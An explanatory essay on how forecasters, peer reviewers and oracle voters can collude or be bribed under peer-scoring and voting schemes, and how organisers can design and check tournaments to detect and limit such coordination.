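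The simulated conference had 6,000 papers and 9,000 reviewers. Colluding in pairs raised the chance that a colluder's paper was accepted from 25.0% to 28.2%. When 5% of reviewers colluded in pairs and hid their bids among genuine ones, they displaced 51 honest papers. Colluders who combined all three tricks displaced 70. The average quality of accepted papers barely changed, because most swaps involved borderline papers. All these figures come from simulation because no conference publishes its bids and assignments. Several inputs, including the penalty for getting caught, are assumptions.

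### When one answer pays both partners

Forecasters under peer scoring may not need this enforcement. Suppose the organiser scores Anna against Bob and Bob against Anna, and both have agreed to write 7. Each earns 100 by keeping the agreement and nothing by breaking it alone. Writing 7 helps Anna as well as Bob, so even two strangers who would never meet again could trust each other to keep the deal.

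The organiser can make the forecasters' position more like the reviewers' by never letting two people score each other. Suppose Anna's pay depends on Bob's answer, Bob's on Charlie's and Charlie's on Anna's. If Bob writes 7 to help Anna, and Charlie is honest, Anna earns 100 and Bob earns nothing. Honest work is worth 50 to each of them, as in the earlier example, so they would have earned 100 between them anyway, and no side payment can leave both better off. The deal works again if Charlie joins it, so the organiser should use longer chains and keep their order secret.

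An organiser can also give forecasters less information about who kept a promise. If the organiser pays one total for 30 questions and never publishes individual answers, Anna will find it hard to tell whether a low payment means that Bob broke his promise to write 7 or that she lost on other questions. However, honest forecasters also get less feedback this way.

The reviewers were also vulnerable because one of them had to approach another first. A reviewer who sends a stranger the identifier of her paper gives that stranger the evidence to report her. If being reported would harm her as much as the partnership would benefit her, she should send it only if she is at least 50% sure that the stranger will collude rather than report her. An organiser can create the same doubt among forecasters by rewarding anyone who reports an offer to collude, though a generous reward may tempt people to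 invite offers just to report them.

### A bribe that costs nothing if it works

Outsiders with an interest in the result can organise a group that would not have formed on its own. The clearest example involves *voting oracles*, which pay people for voting with the majority on a fact so that automated contracts, such as bets, can settle without a trusted referee. *The P + epsilon Attack* (Buterin, 2015) describes an attack that Andrew Miller devised against one such design, SchellingCoin.

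Suppose the oracle pays P = 100 for voting with the majority. A briber who wants the false answer to win promises P + ε, here 101, to everyone who votes for it, but only if the true answer wins.

| A voter's choice | Most others vote for the truth | Most others vote for the false answer |
|---|---|---|
| Truth | 100 | 0 |
| False answer, without the promise | 0 | 100 |
| False answer, with the promise | 101 | 100 |

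With this promise, a voter earns more by giving the false answer, however most others vote. If everyone therefore gives it, the false answer wins, the oracle pays each voter the usual 100, and the briber owes nothing.

Voters have to believe that the briber would pay. An automated contract can hold the money and release it according to the published votes. With 101 voters, at most 50 can vote for the false answer and lose, so the briber must lock up 50 × 101 = 5,050. If the attack succeeds, the briber gets the whole sum back.

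The argument has a gap when a single vote can decide the result. In the discussion under DanielVarga (2015), in *[LINK] The P + epsilon Attack (Precommitment in cryptoeconomics)*, the commenter Woett doubted that accepting the bribe could be a dominant strategy. Suppose 51 people vote for the truth and 50 for the false answer. The honest voters earn 100 each, and if one of them switched, the false answer would win and she would still earn 100. Nobody gains by switching alone, the truth wins, and the briber has to pay the full 5,050. But this holds only if the split is exactly 51 to 50. If 60 people were voting for the truth, any one of them could earn an extra 1 by taking the bribe.

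Some voters would refuse a bribe of an extra 1 out of honesty, or because they own the oracle's tokens and don't want them to become worthless. The second motive is weak for small holders. A small holder who thinks her own vote won't change the result may as well take the bribe and hope that the others refuse it.

### A disputed vote on Polymarket

Something like this happened in March 2025 on Polymarket, a site where people bet on future events. Polymarket sends disputed results to a separate oracle, UMA, whose token holders vote on the outcome. Their votes are weighted by the tokens they have committed, and they lose some of those tokens if they vote against the majority. A market with about $7 million in trades asked whether Ukraine would agree to a mineral deal with the United States before April. It settled as "yes", although the two countries had not reached a deal.

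A security researcher who posts as Vladimir S. said one large holder had cast about 5 million tokens from three accounts, roughly 25% of the votes. Polymarket told its users that the result went against their expectations and its own clarification of the rules. It called the situation unprecedented but refused refunds, saying this was not a market failure.

A quarter of the votes can't form a majority alone, so other voters must have chosen "yes" too. They may have misread the rules, expected the large holder to win, or bet on the result. No bribe is needed to explain the vote. But a voter who loses tokens for being in the minority has a reason to follow a large holder, even if she knows the holder is wrong.

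### One person with many accounts

Separating respondents assumes that each account belongs to a different person. Hiding team lists and banning messages doesn't stop someone who controls accounts on both teams, because she can coordinate them without contacting anyone or relying on partners to keep their word.

Suppose one participant holds 15 of the 50 accounts on each of two teams, and the organiser scores every account against a random member of the other team. If she does the task honestly once and submits that answer from all 30 accounts, each account always matches her own accounts and matches the honest outsiders 70% of the time, so it earns an average of 79 out of a possible 100. If she submits a meaningless 7 from every account, each earns an average of only 30. So if she only wants the prize money, she will probably do the work, and the harm is that the organiser counts her one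 opinion 30 times.

If she has also bet on the result elsewhere, she may prefer to lie. Submitting the false answer from all 30 accounts costs her about 1,450 in lost prizes, after allowing for the work she saves. Lying is worthwhile if it raises the value of her bet by more than that.

Payments alone can deter a customer who controls several reviews if at least one respondent is honest, but the payments needed rise steeply with the number of reviews she controls. In the plumber example, Jurca and Faltings scaled the payments so that lying always costs at least 1. The largest payment then has to be about 46 if she controls three of the six reviews, and 5,569 if she controls five.

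Counting votes by tokens makes extra accounts useless, since splitting three million tokens across three accounts gives no more power than holding them in one. But it also lets anyone rich enough buy the result. Identity checks keep the rule of one vote per person, but they take time, put off people who want to stay anonymous, and don't stop somebody from paying 30 real people to use their names. They don't stop bribery either, since a briber can pay voters whose identities are genuine.

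### Deposits, appeals and forks

Deposits make the P + ε promise riskier for the briber. If voters lose a deposit of 400 for voting with the minority, the briber has to promise 501 instead of 101, and lock up 25,050 instead of 5,050. A successful attack still costs the briber nothing. Deposits also make honesty riskier, because a voter who expects the false answer to win stands to lose 400 by telling the truth.

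Appeals let a losing side ask for a larger jury. If each appeal doubles the jury, five appeals turn 10 voters into 320, and the briber needs correspondingly more money to make a credible promise. But voters in the early rounds earn most by predicting the final ruling, so they will be honest only if they expect the last jury to be honest. Giving the last appeal to an anchor judge whom the briber can't identify would give voters a reason to expect an honest ruling, but the system would again rely on a trusted person.

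In *The Subjectivity / Exploitability Tradeoff*, also from 2015, Buterin argues that many such systems can withstand collusion up to a certain size but can be exploited by a large enough group. One remedy for that case is *forking*, in which users split the system into two copies, one for each answer, and each decide which to keep using. If they abandon the copy with the false answer, its tokens lose their value and the attackers lose their money.

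Forking requires users to judge the disputed fact for themselves. Most could check whether two governments had signed a deal, but they can't check whether the chance of human extinction by 2100 is 1% or 6%. Forking also splits the system, which is far too disruptive for everyday disputes, so a small lie may go unpunished.

### Closing the panel

An organiser who is buying forecasts rarely needs an open vote. She can recruit and pay only people whose identities she knows, which stops anyone from adding accounts, and she can keep the list secret, which makes respondents harder to find and bribe.

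The designer should also avoid giving respondents proof of what they answered. A briber who doesn't know who is on the panel can still publicly offer money to anyone who proves that they were on it and answered 90%. Publishing individual answers, or giving respondents a commitment code like the one described earlier, would provide that proof. If respondents can show only a screenshot that anyone could fake, the briber can't verify their answers.

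If the panel is closed, everyone else has to trust the organiser, who could choose respondents with convenient opinions or alter their answers. A closed panel also excludes outsiders who have unusual evidence. To hear from them, the organiser can let anyone submit documents and arguments through an open form, and pay only the panel for forecasts.

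## Running a round and checking it for coordination

Suppose an organiser recruits 120 people with good forecasting records and picks 60 at random for a peer-scored tournament of 12 questions. Eight questions are about events before 2100, which nobody can score in time. The other four are about events in the eight weeks after the round closes, such as whether a particular government will fall. The remaining 60 answer only those four questions, and the organiser pays them for accuracy once the outcomes are known. These numbers are invented.

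| Choice | Failure it targets | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Six random teams of ten, with known friends on the same team | Deals between people who score each other | Evidence found by one team may not reach the others |
| Sealed first answers, given alone in week one | Copying, and following the group | An extra week, and less informed answers |
| Two versions of every question, each seen by three teams | Convergence on a round number or a phrase | A pilot, and honest answers that may differ between versions |
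| A shared file of evidence, team discussion and sealed final answers in week two | Forecasters leaving out evidence that others lack | A mistake in the file can reach everybody |
| Four anchor judges, with two answering each of six questions | Coordination of any kind | Expert fees, and some reward for guessing the judges' views |
| Four questions that resolve soon | Laziness and shared error that would otherwise go unnoticed | Four questions that nobody needed peer scoring to answer |
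| A separate group paid on outcomes | Mistaking ordinary habits for coordination | Twice as many recruits |
| A short written reason for every answer | Numbers with no work behind them | Perhaps ten minutes per answer |

On six questions, the two versions use different units, such as the chance over the whole period and the chance per week or year. On the other six, one version is about the event happening and the other is about it not happening. The four short-range questions include two of each kind. Everyone answers these four first, so that the outcome-paid group, which has a third of the work, isn't fresher than the others when it reaches them.

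The organiser scores each forecaster against a judge on six questions, and on the other six against the median of a randomly drawn team that saw the other version. Matching a judge earns 300 points and matching a team earns 100. Forecasters know that half the questions have judges, but not which half. With the match rates used earlier, honest work earns an average of 85 points per question even if every peer colludes, while giving the colluders' answer earns 65. Peer scoring is more complicated than a flat fee for the six questions without judges, but it gives forecasters some reason to work on those questions even if they guess which ones they are.

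A random draw after the round decides whether the organiser pays each forecaster for her first or her final answer, so both matter.

### Checks to fix before the round opens

The tournament produces 720 first answers, and anyone who searches that many for odd patterns will find some. So the organiser should write down the checks and their thresholds beforehand. If the organiser publishes a hash of the plan, as in commit-and-reveal, others can later verify that it hasn't changed, and forecasters don't learn in advance what to avoid.

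The simplest check counts how many first answers fall exactly on certain round values. The list comes from the matching-only group in the pilot.

The organiser can also check who agrees with whom. The 60 forecasters form 1,770 pairs, of which 270 are on the same team, 600 are on different teams that saw the same version, and 900 saw different versions. The organiser converts all the answers to one scale and compares the average distance between paired answers across the three sets. If a cue in the wording influenced the answers, pairs who saw the same version will be closer than pairs who didn't. If teammates talked before answering, same-team pairs will be closest. Because each forecaster belongs to 59 pairs, a standard significance test would exaggerate the evidence. It is safer to reshuffle the team labels several thousand times and count how often the shuffled teams show as large a gap.

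The organiser can also look for pairs who match too often, but the threshold must be high. Suppose any two honest forecasters give the same answer, to the nearest point, 15% of the time. The chance that a given pair matches on at least eight of the 12 questions is then about 0.00007. With 1,770 pairs, such a pair would still appear in about one honest round in eight, and a pair with nine or more matches in about one in a hundred. Forecasters who read the same newspapers will match more often than this calculation assumes.

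Submission times have the same problem. If 60 people submit at random moments during a week, about two pairs will submit within five minutes of each other by chance. Real submissions cluster in the evening and just before the deadline, so there will be more such pairs. Close times suggest coordination only if the same people keep submitting together or their answers also match.

Accuracy on the four short-range questions is a weak check because four outcomes are very few. If each event independently has a 30% chance of happening, there is a 24% chance that none of them happens. In that case, lazy forecasters who wrote 10% for every event look more accurate than people who correctly wrote 30%.

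Finally, two readers who don't know how the organiser paid each forecaster can read the written reasons with the numbers removed, and write down the number that each forecaster's reasons support. For example, a forecaster might say that such an event has happened once in ten years and give no reason to expect another now. These reasons support a probability of about 1.5% over eight weeks. If she answered 10%, she based her number on something other than her written reasons.

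| Check | What it can reveal | How a careful group evades it | What to do after a positive result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Piling up on round values | Tacit coordination, or crude collusion | Agrees on 11%, or spreads its answers from 9% to 12% | Compare with the outcome-paid group, then ask new forecasters in a new version |
| Agreement within and across versions and teams | Tacit coordination on wording, or collusion between particular people | Converts its answer for each version and adds small differences | Score the people concerned against a judge, and compare their reasons |
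| Clusters of submission times | Collusion, or one person with several accounts | Submits hours apart | Check identities, and do nothing on the strength of times alone |
| Accuracy on resolvable questions | Shared error if both payment groups miss in the same direction; tacit coordination or laziness if only the peer-scored group does | Works honestly on these four questions and coordinates on the other eight | Look for a source that misled people, and put less trust in the long-range answers |
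| Reasons that don't support the number | Tacit coordination, or collusion; shared error if many reasons rest on one source | Chooses the number first and invents an argument for it | Interview the forecaster, and check the common source |

A group can easily evade the last check by asking a chatbot to write its reasons. Xing and Brian note that software can't reliably identify machine-written reviews without accusing more honest reviewers than a conference could tolerate. An interview is harder to fake, especially if the organiser asks the forecaster how one new fact would change her forecast.

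### Fifteen answers of exactly 10%

Suppose that on one short-range question, 15 of the 30 forecasters who gave a chance for the whole eight weeks wrote exactly 10%. That is equivalent to a weekly chance of about 1.3%, but only 3 of the 30 who answered the weekly version wrote that.

*Fisher's exact test* measures how surprising this would be if the version made no difference. There are 18 such answers among 60 forecasters. If they fell at random between the two groups of 30, the chance of getting exactly 15 in the first group would be

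C(30, 15) × C(30, 3) ÷ C(60, 18) = 0.00068

where C(n, k) is the number of ways of choosing k people from n. Adding the chances of 16, 17 and 18 gives 0.00075. Doubling that, to allow for equally lopsided splits in the other direction, gives a p-value of 0.0015.

If the organiser named one value per question in advance, she has 12 such tests, and the chance that at least one gives a result this strong by luck is at most 1.8%. If she instead tried five round values on every question after seeing the answers, she would have 60 tests, and that upper bound would rise to 9%.

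So the version almost certainly affected what people wrote, but that doesn't mean they coordinated. Honest forecasters who believe the chance is between 8% and 12% will often write 10%, because few people think they can tell 9% from 10%. In the weekly version, the same beliefs run from about 1.0% to 1.6%, and people who round will write 1% or 1.5%, which convert to 7.7% and 11.4%. Hardly anybody would write 1.3%, so rounding could produce 15 and 3 without anyone thinking about a peer.

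The outcome-paid group is a useful comparison because its members saw the same two versions and had no reason to match anyone. Suppose 13 of its 30 forecasters in the whole-period version also wrote 10%. Then the peer-scored group's 15 is not unusual, and rounding explains it. But if only 5 of the 30 did, the difference has a p-value of 0.013, which suggests that peer scoring drew people towards 10%. They may have expected others to choose it, or they may have worked less and rounded more. The readers' verdicts on the forecasters' reasons help to separate these explanations, though not perfectly.

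A group of 30 will miss smaller effects. If 8 of the outcome-paid forecasters wrote 10%, the p-value would be 0.11, and the organiser couldn't tell whether payment mattered. The comparison also covers only the short-range questions. People know less about 2100, so even honest forecasters may round more on questions about it.

Reversed questions give a cleaner test, because 90% is as round as 10%. If 15 of 30 people wrote 10% in one version and only 3 of 30 wrote 90% in the other, rounding would be a poor explanation. If many people wrote 10% in both versions, that would be stronger evidence of coordination, since those answers would contradict each other.

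It also matters which teams the 15 people belong to. If they are spread over all three teams that saw the version, they probably converged without talking. All ten members of one team would write 10% by luck about three times in 10,000. In that case, since they answered before any official contact, the organiser should ask whether they had already been in touch or are friends who rely on the same sources.

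### How often detection succeeds

Experiments on peer review at computer science conferences, where reviewers can collude by bidding to review one another's papers, suggest that checks like these will miss a lot of coordination. Jecmen, Shah and colleagues tested whether an organiser could find groups of colluding reviewers using only the bids and author lists in *On the Detection of Reviewer-Author Collusion Rings From Paper Bidding* (2024).

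In one study, researchers started with two sets of bids that they assumed were honest, one from 596 reviewers at a real conference and one partly synthetic set with 2,483 reviewers. They chose reviewers at random to act as a ring and added bids by those reviewers on one another's papers. They then ran algorithms that search for groups with unusually many such bids, including some designed to catch fake followers and fake product reviews.

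When ten colluders bid on all of one another's papers, the group that the best algorithm flagged overlapped with the real ring by only 31% on average. Overlap here is the number of people in both groups divided by the number in at least one, so an algorithm that flagged ten people, five of them colluders, would score 33%.

Some honest groups bid heavily on one another's papers because they work on the same subject, and a ring that looks like them escapes detection. But the algorithms also missed rings that were denser than any honest group of the same size, partly because they were not given the ring's size. In the real conference's data, two algorithms were very good at detecting rings of 20 or more that placed at least 80% of their possible bids. No algorithm reliably found a ring of 16 at the same density, and 30% of that ring's papers were assigned to at least one of its own members.

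Jecmen and colleagues had to invent their colluders' behaviour because nobody has records of real rings. *A Dataset on Malicious Paper Bidding in Peer Review* (2022) offers some support for their choice. Participants in that study's mock conference bid first honestly and then as cheats, and according to Jecmen and colleagues, the most common way of cheating was the dense bidding they simulated. A tournament organiser can use the same method by asking a few pilot participants to collude and try to avoid getting caught, then seeing which checks detect them.

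Combining different kinds of evidence should help, because a group that avoids one check can become easier to catch with another. When colluders in Xing and Brian's simulations passed favours round a ring, the score of a detector that looks for direct exchanges fell from 0.156 to 0.032, where 1 means catching every colluder and accusing nobody else. But the score of a detector that looks for dense groups rose from 0.069 to 0.110. All these scores are poor, and no single detector scored above 0.322 against any strategy when the detectors could wrongly flag 5% of honest reviewers.

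In a tournament of 60, that 5% false-positive rate is a serious problem. If four forecasters are colluding and a check catches two of them, it will also flag about three of the 56 honest ones, so most of the people it flags will be innocent.

These results come from bids rather than forecasts, so they don't give a detection rate for a forecasting tournament. An organiser with written reasons, times and two versions of each question has more kinds of evidence than Jecmen and colleagues gave their algorithms. But she also has far fewer participants, and a deal between three of them leaves few traces.

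### The attack on Replication Markets

Replication Markets asked people to forecast whether 3,000 published findings in the social and behavioural sciences would hold up if other researchers repeated the studies. Only about 5% of the findings would be tested this way, so the team used peer scoring for its surveys. *Estimating credibility of science claims* (Gordon, 2021) describes the plan.

Each monthly round covered about 300 findings, and the surveys stayed open for a week. Participants answered in batches of ten findings, using a slider from 0 to 100 to estimate the chance that each would replicate. They also predicted what share of participants would answer above 50%, and could explain their reasoning in a text box. The top four participants in each batch won $80, $40, $20 and $20. The team recruited people through mailing lists and social media.

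The payment rule, called *surrogate scoring*, builds a substitute for the missing outcome. If the average forecast for a finding is 70%, the organiser draws a "yes" with 70% probability and treats it as the reference answer. This answer will sometimes be wrong, so the rule corrects for its estimated error rate. In the simplest case, where the reference is wrong a share e of the time whichever answer is true, the corrected score is

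((1 − e) × score against the reference − e × score against the opposite answer) ÷ (1 − 2e)

If e is 20%, a forecaster gets 1.33 times her score against the reference, minus 0.33 times her score against the opposite answer. On average, this equals the score she would have earned against the truth.

The correction works only if the estimate of e is right, and both the reference and the estimate come from participants' reports. If honest forecasts average 70% and a third of the participants agree to write 0, the average falls to 47%, and the reference becomes slightly more likely to be "no" than "yes".

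Twardy, a member of the team, wrote in an online comment that in the eighth round they discovered a coordinated "attack" of about that size, making up about a third of the surveys. It would have changed some forecasts and won some prizes, though less than the team had feared. He had argued that the scoring method takes a lot of coordination to defeat and that answering truthfully was probably a good strategy.

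The episode partly supports that argument, because the attackers did limited damage even though they supplied a third of the surveys. But they would still have won prizes if nobody had noticed them, so the payment rule wasn't enough by itself. The comment doesn't explain how the team found them, and a group that supplied 3% of the surveys would have been much harder to spot. Gordon's plan excluded people who answered too few surveys, but cheats who answered many would easily pass that check.

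Center for Open Science's *Large-Scale Collaboration Releases New Findings on Research Credibility* reports that the project's best-performing measure had a 78% success rate in predicting replications. This is weak evidence for peer scoring, because the project also ran prediction markets that paid out on real replications, and choosing the best of several measures afterwards inflates the result.

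The team held back the survey prizes until the markets had closed so that people's survey results wouldn't influence their trading. The delay is worth copying, since it also left at least two weeks to examine the surveys before paying anybody.

### Acting on a positive result

The organiser of the 60-person tournament can wait in the same way until the four short-range questions resolve. If a check suggests coordination, she should hold payment only on the affected questions and score the people involved against a judge or a team with no suspected members.

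People who converged on 10% without talking broke no rule, and she should pay them what the scoring rule gives them. The question is at fault, and she should put a different version of it to new forecasters. She should withhold a prize only if she has evidence of an actual agreement, such as messages, copied text in the reasons or one person behind two accounts. Jecmen and colleagues urge conferences to investigate thoroughly by hand before acting against anyone, since a false accusation can ruin a reviewer's reputation and career. It can do the same to forecasters whose future work depends on their record.

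The organiser still has to publish a forecast, whatever she decides about the money. Deleting every answer of 10% would also delete the honest ones, and could push the median away from the truth. She can publish the median with and without the answers of people she has good evidence against, next to the judges' answers. If the figures are 10%, 11% and 12%, the suspected deal hardly matters. If they are 10%, 25% and 30%, readers should know that the headline number depends on whose answers the organiser trusted.
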